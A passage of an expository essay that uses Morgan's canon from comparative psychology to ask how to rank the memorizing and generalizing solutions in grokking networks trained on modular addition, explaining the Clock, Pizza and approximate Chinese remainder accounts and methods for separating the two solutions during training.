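# Memorizing and generalizing solutions in grokking as a test of how to rank explanations

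## The question and the network that tests it

In grokking, or delayed generalization, a neural network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on unseen data only after much more training. The most closely studied case is a small network that learns modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Early in training, the network correctly answers the sums in its training data but fails on nearly all others. Much later, it answers every sum correctly. Researchers have examined the internal workings of such networks and found two computations: a memorizing solution, which gives correct answers only on the pairs of numbers in the training data, and a generalizing solution, which gives correct answers on all pairs.

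Both computations can produce the same right answer to a sum, so an observer who sees only the answer has two explanations that fit equally well. Students of animal behaviour have argued since the 1890s over how to choose between such explanations. The traditional advice is to prefer the "lower" one, but there is much less agreement on what makes an explanation lower. Researchers can test several definitions on the modular-addition network, where the facts are known.

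### Morgan's canon

The advice comes from C. Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), a British polymath who wanted to make the study of animal minds scientific. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), he wrote that "in no case may we interpret an action" as the result of "a higher psychical faculty" if it can be interpreted as the result of one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon.

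*Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026) reproduces Morgan's drawing of his dog lifting a gate latch with its head. The dog first lifted the latch by accident and later learned to open the gate that way. A visitor who saw only the learned behavior might suppose that the dog understood latches. The canon requires the visitor to conclude instead that the dog came to repeat a lucky movement because it had led to freedom.

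The "psychological scale" in the rule is evolutionary. Morgan assumed that organisms had evolved along diverging lines of increasing bodily complexity, that mental complexity had increased with it, and that both had so far gone furthest in human beings. The problem was to judge how far a given animal had come. Since higher faculties evolve from lower precursors, an animal may not yet have the higher faculty, and an observer should not assume it does without good reason. In a paragraph he added after the first edition, Morgan replaced "faculty" with "processes" and wrote of a "scale of psychological evolution and development". He also allowed the higher interpretation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

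Morgan never wrote the scale out as a list, so Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, infers it from the order of the chapters in Morgan's book. They begin with association, move through memory and sense-experience to the perception of relations and conceptual thought, and then turn to whether animals reason, which Morgan concluded they probably do not. Later psychologists, including Thomas, proposed their own hierarchies, but according to Thomas none won general acceptance.

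### Whether the canon is a rule of simplicity

Many psychologists have read the canon as a special case of Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not posit more than one needs. Thomas calls this a misrepresentation. He finds it in Wesley Mills as early as 1899 and in Margaret Washburn in 1908, and he thinks E. G. Boring's *History of Experimental Psychology* (1929) misled many others.

His main evidence comes from the page after the canon. There Morgan considers the objection that it would often be simpler to credit an animal with reason than to explain its behaviour as the complex result of practical experience. He grants that it may seem simpler, but replies that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Divine creation is a simpler account of living things than evolution, and a sudden rift in the earth is a simpler account of the Colorado canyon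 than long ages of erosion. He adds that the explanation by reasoning is simple only because it puts the complexity into the animal's mind. A defender of the simplicity reading could find some support in this, since complexity here counts against the higher explanation. But Morgan was objecting to people assuming a complex mind without sound evidence, rather than to the complexity itself.

The philosopher Elliott Sober agrees with Thomas on the main point. According to his entry on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologists around B. F. Skinner took Morgan's canon for a version of the razor, although Morgan had denied that it was one. Sober classes the canon as a razor of denial, under which one holds that an unneeded cause is absent, rather than a razor of silence, under which one makes no claim about it. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*,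 Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) trace Morgan's argument to the assumptions that an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. If the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the higher one would have brought no new advantage for natural selection to act on.

Halina reports that the simplicity reading is still the dominant one, though those who hold it disagree about what simplicity is. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether chimpanzees learn about causes as humans do. The hypothesis that chimpanzees have only associative learning involves fewer cognitive processes, but the hypothesis that they have both kinds of learning may require fewer evolutionary changes, because they are closely related to humans, who have both. Halina also describes a rival reading, in which the canon is a safeguard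 against anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting animals with human traits. Thomas objects to this reading too, because Morgan held that people can interpret other minds only by analogy with their own, which built some anthropomorphism into his method.

### What "lower" can mean for a trained network

None of this ranks the two solutions in a neural network. A network has no ancestors and is not part of the diverging lines of organisms that Morgan had in mind. The two assumptions that Clatterbuck and Sober identify do not carry over either. Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, which is not natural selection among organisms, and nobody has shown that a network must have a memorizing solution to have a generalizing one.

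An analogy with animal learning doesn't establish that memorizing ranks below generalizing on Morgan's scale. Thomas allows that psychologists can agree on parts of a scale, for instance that rote learning is lower than concept learning, and memorizing sums looks much like rote learning. But Halina explains that researchers often call associative learning simple because it is so widespread among animals, appearing in nearly all vertebrates and in some invertebrates, such as honeybees and cuttlefish. There is no comparable survey of how widespread memorizing is among networks. The order of events in training doesn't establish the ranking either. Memorization comes first, but this doesn't show that the later solution developed from it, as Morgan's scale requires.

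An observer who wants to keep the form of the canon has to supply another standard for "lower". Four measures are available here:

- Weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, the weights being the adjustable numbers in a network, and a smaller norm is lower.
- Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a solution in a stated code, and a shorter description is lower.
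- Number of representations is a count of the distinct internal quantities that an explanation attributes to the network, and fewer is lower.
- Likeness to human thinking is the closeness of a computation to the way a person would do the same sum, and less likeness is lower.

The first three use the simplicity reading of the canon in different ways, and the last uses the reading about anthropomorphism. They may not agree with one another.

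### The running example

The task is to compute (a + b) mod 113, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more. For example, 20 + 30 gives 50, and 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, counting 100 + 50 and 50 + 100 separately, and they form a square table with an answer in every cell.

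Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used this task for the main experiment in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, and their set-up is the running example here. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and kept the other 8,940 or so as a test. The network was a transformer, the type also used in language models, with a single layer.

The network receives each number as an arbitrary token, a string of 113 digits that are all 0 except for a single 1, whose position identifies the number. This code doesn't indicate that 100 is larger than 50 or that 51 comes after 50. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which uses tokens in the same way, compares the task to a Sudoku puzzle. The network has to fill in the blank cells of a table, and it can learn about a symbol only from how it appears with other symbols in the cells already filled.

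For every pair, the network produces 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the network's answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the network gives the correct answer probability q, the loss for that pair is −ln q, and the training loss is the average over all training pairs. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers has a loss of about 4.73, and the loss approaches zero as q approaches one. The training loss can keep falling after every training answer is correct, because a wider gap between the correct answer's logit and the others still raises q.

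Training makes many small changes to the weights, each of which lowers the training loss a little. Nanda and colleagues used all the training pairs at every step, so each step was one epoch, or full pass through the data, and they ran 40,000 steps. They also applied weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions with a small norm. At their settings, each step removes a thousandth of every weight. A weight that receives no other change falls to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps, so a weight can survive a long run only if the updates that lower the training loss keep restoring it. The network has well over 200,000 weights and was trained on about 3,830 sums, so it had ample capacity to store the answers one by one.

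### Grokking as first reported

Power and colleagues at OpenAI named the phenomenon grokking. In their best-known example, a network is trained on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on the training equations climbs almost at once and is close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the remaining equations stays near chance, which is about 1% with 97 possible answers, until about step 100,000. Then it rises, and it reaches the level of the training accuracy at close to a million steps. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had memorized its examples and would learn nothing more.

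The loss on unseen equations makes the delay seem even stranger. It rises from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so by this measure the network spent most of that time getting worse at equations it would later solve.

The delay in that example is so long partly because Power and colleagues chose a run without weight decay, and raised the limit to a million steps, to show how late generalization can begin. They used weight decay in most of their other experiments, and found that it more than halved the training data needed compared with most of the alternatives they tried. The delay also depended heavily on the amount of data. On one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, when the networks trained on around 25 to 30% of the data, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data the two curves rose more or less together.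 On some tasks the networks never generalized. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the equations.

Apart from zero, division is the same kind of problem as the running example. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitably chosen number, so multiplying or dividing amounts to adding or subtracting exponents. Since the symbols are arbitrary tokens, division modulo 97 without zero is the same task for a network as subtraction modulo 96. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that transformers trained on modular multiplication reduce it to addition in this way.

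The delay is shorter in the running example. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting points. In all five, training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low and then rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. In their set-up, grokking did not occur without weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning any method that keeps a network from fitting its data too freely. The network in Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay. The results are compatible because the networks, tasks and training rules differed, but they show that grokking does not always require weight decay.

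### Why this case suits the question

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in simpler statistical methods such as linear regression. Modular addition has the advantage that researchers know in detail how the trained network does it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses it as a case study in how networks acquire algorithms. The generalizing solution is built from sines and cosines. The memorizing solution, which works more like a lookup table, can also be measured.

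The case also has the form that the canon requires, because the answer to a training pair has two sufficient explanations. If 100 + 50 is a training pair, for example, either solution yields 37. The memorizing solution does not yield the answer for pairs outside the training set, which leaves no choice between explanations. The ranking therefore concerns the training pairs, where accuracy cannot separate the two solutions.

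An observer who has made that choice about an animal usually cannot check it. Morgan illustrated this with an imaginary chronometer that could think and tried to understand other timepieces without seeing their works. It could watch their hands and hear them tick, but it would have to explain them all by a mainspring and a balance wheel like its own, and it would be wrong about a clock that ran on weights and a pendulum. But researchers who study the modular-addition network can read every weight, remove one part of the computation at a time, and see which answers change.

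## How the generalizing network adds

Nanda and colleagues recovered the generalizing solution from the trained network's weights. In their account, the network places each number on a circle, adds by rotating, and then compares each of the 113 possible answers with the resulting angle. They call the procedure Fourier multiplication, after Fourier analysis, which breaks patterns down into waves.

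### The algorithm

On a clock with 113 hours, each hour is 1/113 of a full turn, and adding b moves the hand forward b hours. The network uses several clock faces at once, each with a different frequency k. An hour on a face with frequency k is k/113 of a turn, so the number a sits ka/113 of a turn from the top. Since 113 hours make exactly k full turns, 150 and 37 have the same position on every face, and the network needs no separate step for subtracting 113.

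Two quantities fix a position on a circle: the cosine and the sine of its angle. If w stands for 2πk/113, the angle of a is wa, and cos(wa) and sin(wa) are the Fourier features of a at frequency k. The few frequencies that a trained network actually uses are its key frequencies. The network in the running example has five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
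2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the angle of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The third step gives 1 if c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns, and less than 1 for every other c. The network adds these cosines over the key frequencies to get the logit for c.

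In the sum 100 + 50, for example, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn at frequency 14, because 14 × 100 is 1,400, which leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113. The same calculation puts 50 at 22/113. The cosine and sine are about −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50. The angle-addition identities then give the sum a cosine of about −0.86 and a sine of about −0.50. These are the values at 66/113 of a turn, which is the position of 37, the sum modulo 113, because 14 × 37 is 518, which leaves a remainder of 66.

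### Why one frequency is not enough

At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores about 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, 37. The two differ by 8, and 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full turn of 113, so they are neighbours on this circle. At frequency 35 they are almost opposite each other, because 35 × 8 is 280, which leaves a remainder of 54 when divided by 113, close to half a turn. At this frequency, 45 scores about −0.99. Adding the scores at the two frequencies gives 2 for 37 and almost 0 for 45.

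Those two frequencies still do not rule out 53, which is wrong by 16 and scores above 0.96 on both. Frequency 52 counts heavily against it. These are the scores for 100 + 50 when all five frequencies have equal weight:

| Frequency | 37 (right) | 45 (wrong by 8) | 53 (wrong by 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
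| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores above 2.59, because the waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. A network that used only frequency 14 would still rank 37 first, but by a margin of less than 0.002. To give 37 a probability near one, it would have to multiply its logits by a very large factor.

### Evidence that the network does this

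The network first looks up each number in the embedding, a learned table that holds 128 quantities for each of the 113 numbers. If the network uses Fourier features, these quantities should rise and fall in regular waves as the number runs from 0 to 112. There are 56 possible frequencies for such waves, but Nanda and colleagues found only six of appreciable size in the embedding, and the later layers made significant use of five of them.

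The attention layer then forms weighted averages of the information about a and b. Because the weights also depend on a and b, the layer can produce products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Two of its four units, called heads, approximately compute such products, each at one frequency, and the other two amplify the key frequencies. The results go to 512 neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. For 433 of these neurons, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the output.

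The last stage converts the neurons' outputs into logits. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduce this stage's weights with an error below 0.55%. Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activity along the ten matching directions and found that a cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in each. Five cosines of w(a + b − c), one per key frequency, explained 95% of the variation across the more than 1.4 million logits.

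A formula can fit a network's activity well even if the network does not use the pattern. Nanda and colleagues therefore also ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced part of the computation and measured the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
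| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

The last row is the most informative. Without those ten directions, the network's loss is higher than the 4.73 it would get by spreading probability evenly over all the answers. Removing everything else lowers the loss slightly, which suggests that the remainder is mostly noise. The size of those improvements doesn't mean much, because the losses are all close to zero. Removing any single key frequency also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

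Nanda and colleagues' four other networks showed the same pattern with different frequencies. One of them used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all other frequencies lowered it.

### How neurons without multiplication can add angles

This evidence is strongest for what the network computes at the end. It is weaker for how the neurons produce that result, because a ReLU neuron does not multiply its inputs. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how neurons produce it in a simpler network that has no attention layer and adds modulo 23.

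In He and colleagues' network, each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, both with the same frequency and phase (sideways shift). The neuron's output weights form a third wave with the same frequency and twice the phase. In their analysis, He and colleagues replace ReLU with squaring. A neuron's contribution to the logit for c is then proportional to cos²(w(a − b)/2) multiplied by a sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) and unwanted terms that depend on the neuron's phase. Since the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds up many neurons, and the cos(w(a + b − c)) term remains.

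The factor in front does not cancel, because it is the same for every neuron at that frequency. Multiplying it by the cosine gives ½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c)). Summed over all frequencies, this has its highest peak at the right answer and peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 17 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer is 3 and the smaller peaks are at 11 and 18. The network still answers correctly because the peak at 3 is higher.

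He and colleagues also tested which part of the neurons' response matters. They trained a network with ReLU, then replaced it with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential. It fell to 4.1% when the neurons passed on their input unchanged and to 3.6% with the cube, both about what guessing among 23 answers would give. Unlike the others, the two functions that failed only change the sign of their output when the input changes sign. The network depends on the part of the response that is the same for an input and its negative, which for ReLU is half the absolute value.

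### The Clock and the Pizza

The dependence on a − b had already led to a dispute about which algorithm these networks use. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network in the running example, and the other had constant attention, which always gives a and b equal weight and so cannot multiply one by the other. Both kinds learned circles and reached perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock, and argued that the network with constant attention uses a different one, which they called the Pizza.

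The Clock multiplies Fourier features to add the two angles. The Pizza works as follows:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as in the Clock.
2. Take the midpoint between the two positions. Seen from the centre, it lies at half the angle of the sum or exactly opposite. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line. The areas closest to each line are pairs of opposite pizza slices.
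3. Use absolute values to find the line. The network has to treat both ends of the line alike and double the angle. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| does both, since it stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t.
4. Compare the result with each candidate answer, as in the Clock.

A pair of ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, with one neuron active for positive inputs and the other for negative ones. The generalizing network does not multiply one input by the other at any step.

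At a single frequency, the Clock gives candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The Pizza gives it approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), where the extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For example, 100 + 50 and 77 + 73 both give 37. At frequency 14, the Clock scores 37 at 1 for both sums, while the Pizza scores it at 0.82 for 100 + 50 and only 0.014 for 77 + 73. The second score is low because 77 and 73 lie almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. A Pizza network has to make up for such low scores with its other frequencies. At frequencies 35 and 52, for instance, the score for 77 + 73 would be 0.73 and 0.88.

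Zhong and colleagues found these signs of the Pizza in the network with constant attention:

- The logit of the correct answer depended clearly on a − b. In the network with ordinary attention it did not.
- Small changes to the embedding of a had nearly the same effect on a logit as small changes to the embedding of b, with a similarity of 99%. This is what one expects if the network uses only the midpoint. The figure for the other network was 33%.
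- When Zhong and colleagues kept just one of the network's circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The network then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b.

They also trained networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. The Pizza dominated below a certain strength and the Clock dominated above it. This threshold was higher in wider networks. Some networks near the threshold may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

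Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks passed Zhong and colleagues' test for a circular embedding, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones did. In some of the rest, the embedding formed a line or a more complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, describes the circular layout as "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues used a strict test and varied the design of their networks widely, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a network that generalizes on this task may not have the circular solution.

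### Whether the Clock occurs in practice

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two kinds of attention lead to different algorithms. They downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each, they examined the total inputs, before the ReLU rule, to all the neurons that shared a frequency. A Clock should put the input pairs on a circle at this stage, since only the angle of the sum remains. Both networks instead spread the pairs over a filled disc, like the Pizza's midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

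They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including both kinds of attention. The two attention designs gave very similar results for where each neuron is most active. A design that passes a and b to the neurons side by side, without adding them, gave a third arrangement shaped like the surface of a doughnut. That surface keeps the positions of a and b separate, and flattening it in the right way produces the disc.

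Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two attention designs in every comparison, which qualifies their claim. They class the difference as very strong on the measure of how similarly a logit responds to a and to b. They also report that, with ordinary attention, some neurons receive a term in the sum a + b, as the Clock requires. So the two designs have much the same arrangement in the first layer but do not behave identically.

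The networks in this study added modulo 59 and trained on 90% of the pairs, so the result may not apply to the network in the running example. In the running example's network, the Clock's cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits. If the logits had included the Pizza's full extra factor, the Clock formula could have explained only about 81%, which is the square of the factor's average divided by the average of its square. The network's output is therefore closer to the Clock's than to the Pizza's, whatever shape its first layer has.

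### The approximate Chinese remainder account

Largely the same group had proposed a more general way to unite Clock and Pizza networks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem splits one large modular sum into several small ones. Since 91 is 7 × 13, the remainders of a number from 0 to 90 after division by 7 and by 13 determine that number. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, we can add their remainders modulo 7, which gives 1 + 2 = 3, and modulo 13, which gives 11 + 12 = 23, which leaves remainder 10. The numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, the set of numbers that share a given remainder. The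 only number from 0 to 90 on both lists is 10, so 50 + 51 is 10 modulo 91.

This is impossible for 113, which is prime. But each frequency sorts the numbers into rough groups. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so the neighbourhood of 37 is 21, 29, 37, 45, 53. At frequency 35, numbers that differ by 42 are neighbours, so it is 66, 108, 37, 79, 8. Only 37 is in both. McCracken and colleagues call such a neighbourhood an approximate coset. Each neuron is active when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset, and the network finds the answer by combining neurons from several frequencies. It needs more than two frequencies to score the correct answer comfortably above the others, because real neighbourhoods are much wider than five numbers and the network adds scores rather than comparing lists.

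McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus has factors, and they turned to the approximate version after that expectation failed. Early results showed a preference for frequencies that divide the modulus, but networks often learned only one such frequency, along with several that don't divide it. Neurons at both kinds of frequency looked alike. Across many training settings and networks with one to four layers, the total input to most first-layer neurons was close to a single wave in a plus a single wave in b. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy, though the deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

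Nanda and colleagues had fitted the output of the ReLU rule with products of waves, while McCracken and colleagues fitted its input with a sum of two waves. The two fits are compatible because applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of them.

The account is very permissive, because any wave is positive along some stretch of its circle, and that stretch is by definition an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons of this form are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that their definition makes the proof simple. The substance of the claim is therefore the finding that first-layer neurons are single waves across so many kinds of network. The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem helps describe what the waves do together, and the preference for exact divisors gives the comparison some independent support.

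### When two networks run the same algorithm

Part of the dispute is about the word "algorithm". McCracken and colleagues point out that earlier researchers applied it to the computation at one frequency, while they themselves apply it to the strategy of the whole network. They compare this with breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a map of connected points, which remains the same method even when programmers store the points differently. They also refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts carry that out.

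Some levels of description are unsuitable for deciding whether two networks run the same algorithm. If giving the same answers were enough, every network with perfect accuracy would run the same algorithm, and the memorizing and generalizing solutions would count as the same on the training pairs. Requiring the same weights would mean that no two training runs ever agreed, so the five networks of Nanda and colleagues would have five algorithms.

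We can explain how the network adds with a general template or with the formula for its logits. In the template, a network places numbers on a few circles, narrows down the answer on each and adds the results. The Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm according to the template, but different ones according to their formulas, because only the Pizza's logits depend on a − b. As a result, a Pizza network with only one circle left fails on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other, and someone who knew only the template could not predict which sums it would get wrong. But the template is enough to explain why a network can answer pairs it has never seen.

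The level of description also affects how many solutions there are to rank. The template gives one generalizing solution to compare with the memorizing solution, while the formulas give at least two, which could rank differently. Weight norm does not depend on the level, because anyone can compute it from a network's weights without naming the algorithm. Description length and the number of representations do, because a fuller description has to include the choice of frequencies and the way the network combines a and b, which the template leaves out.

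## What the memorizing network stores, and how to separate the two solutions

Researchers have formulas for the Clock and the Pizza, but none for the memorizing solution. They know that it gets the training pairs right and most other pairs wrong, and descriptions of it seldom go further. Two accounts from 2026 focus on what it lacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a store of observed answers "with little reusable structure". According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a memorizing solution has no particular reason to succeed on other pairs, because those pairs are not near the training pairs in any straightforward sense. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues study both solutions in the same kind of network as the running example, and write that they do not understand the algorithm behind memorization.

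The common phrase "lookup table" describes a network's behaviour but not how the network produces its answers. We can write any computation with finitely many inputs as a table of answers, including the generalizing solution. In a small simulation of grokking, Varma and colleagues wrote both solutions this way. The generalizing table had the right answers for all pairs, while the memorizing table had right answers for the training pairs and confident wrong ones for the rest.

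Failure on unseen pairs is only a rough sign of memorization, because a network that memorizes can still get some of them right. Varma and colleagues note that there are at least two ways to memorize, since a network can give a + b and b + a the same answer or treat them as unrelated. Suppose that 100 + 50 is in the training set and 50 + 100 is not. A network that ignores the order gets 50 + 100 right without memorizing anything more. When the training set is a random 30% of the pairs, about 30% of the unseen pairs appear in it in the opposite order, so this kind of memorization could reach a test accuracy of about 30%.

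### How a network could store its examples

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives the most direct theory of what the memorizing network stores. Tian analyses a network with one layer of neurons and an output layer. Early in training, the neurons' input weights stay close to their random starting values, and only the output weights change much. Each neuron therefore responds to each pair of numbers in an arbitrary but fixed way, and the output layer learns a weighted sum of these responses that reproduces the training answers. In one experiment with addition modulo 71, the network has 2,048 neurons for 2,016 training pairs, which is enough for the output layer to fit almost any set of answers. The network computes every answer from all the neurons together, so it has no separate entry for any sum.

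Tian's analysis does not directly cover the running example, because that network has an attention layer and only 512 neurons for about 3,830 training pairs. It has too few neurons for the simplest kind of lookup table, which uses one neuron for each pair. To memorize the pairs, it must use some neurons for more than one pair.

Tian also argues that this early fit has to come before the neurons can learn useful features, because the corrections that reach the neurons are mostly noise until the output layer has learned something. This is some evidence that the generalizing solution depends on an earlier memorizing one, at least during training. But in the same analysis, if the output weights start at or near zero, a useful signal reaches the neurons in the first steps, before the network has fitted its examples.

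Tian also proves what a single neuron learns when memorizing is the best it can do. The proof assumes that every training pair has the same answer, say 37. If neurons square their input, the best neuron puts all its weight on the most frequent pair, which Tian calls focused memorization. If that pair is 100 + 50, the neuron's output is four times as large for 100 + 50 as for a sum that shares only one of those numbers, in the same position. With ReLU, the neuron instead spreads its weight over all the pairs in proportion to their frequency.

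Tian's theorem explains little about how a network stores thousands of sums with 113 different answers, because a neuron in the theorem does not have to distinguish between answers. If all 113 pairs that give 37 are equally frequent, the spreading neuron gives every number the same weight, so its output is the same for every sum. The theorem is better evidence that training data with too little variety can favour solutions that do not generalize.

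Tian finds that the same network can learn either kind of solution when the data is more varied. In experiments modulo 127 with 20% of the pairs, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, determined which solution the network learned. Networks learned Fourier features at rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but learned features that did not generalize at 0.005.

### Following both solutions through training

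Since nobody has recovered the memorizing solution from the weights, researchers separate it from the generalizing solution by indirect means. Nanda and colleagues do so by frequency. For each possible answer, the logits over the whole table of pairs can be written as a sum of 12,769 waves in a and b, and the key frequencies account for about 20 of them. This gives two measures of progress:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the Fourier part can answer by itself.
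- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the logits lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. It is low if the network can answer those pairs without the Fourier part.

The method assumes that the memorizing solution is spread over many frequencies, so that removing a few has little effect on it. If it were spread evenly, 20 waves would make up less than 0.2% of it. Early in training, excluded loss falls together with training loss, which supports the assumption. The measures can also only be computed after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network.

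Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide training into three phases:

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Begins to fall | Keeps falling |
| Test loss | Stays high | Stays high | Drops suddenly |

Training loss is already low and flat during circuit formation, so the usual curves barely change for 8,000 epochs while the network comes to rely on the Fourier solution for its training pairs. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly in this phase and sharply during cleanup, which Nanda and colleagues attribute to weight decay. Their four other networks went through the same phases. All finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

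Test accuracy can stay poor while the Fourier solution grows, because the network adds the logits of its memorizing and Fourier parts. On an unseen pair, the memorizing part may give a high logit to a wrong answer, and the Fourier part has to outweigh it. In one run that Varma and colleagues followed, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By step 1,500, the Fourier part contributed more than the memorizing part to the right answer's logit, but test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. The network generalized well by step 6,000.

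A trained network is therefore often a mixture of the two solutions, and the mixture can last. In another run, Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 pairs, 12% of the table. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% and stayed there for roughly ten million epochs before it reached 100%.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing the generalizing part as a way to see how the network performs when it relies "solely on memorization". That is true only if memorization is all that remains, but the remainder also contains noise and any waves at frequencies that the network did not keep. A rise in excluded loss is good evidence that the network depends more on the key frequencies, but a low excluded loss doesn't prove that everything left is memorized.

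### Splitting the logits

Varma and colleagues used a related method to get the figures for those steps. They took the cosines of w(a + b − c) at all 56 possible frequencies and measured how much of the network's logits these cosines could reproduce. They assigned that part to the generalizing solution and the remainder to the memorizing solution, assuming that nothing else matters much for the loss.

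They acknowledge that this split overstates the generalizing part. On the training pairs, both solutions give the right answer a high logit and the others low ones, so some of the memorizing solution's output looks like cosines. A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. Take a pure lookup table that contains 30% of the pairs, gives the right answer a logit of 1 on those pairs, and gives 0 everywhere else. The method divides the right answer's logit as follows:

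| Pair | Table's logit | Assigned to generalizing | Assigned to memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the table | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Not in the table | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

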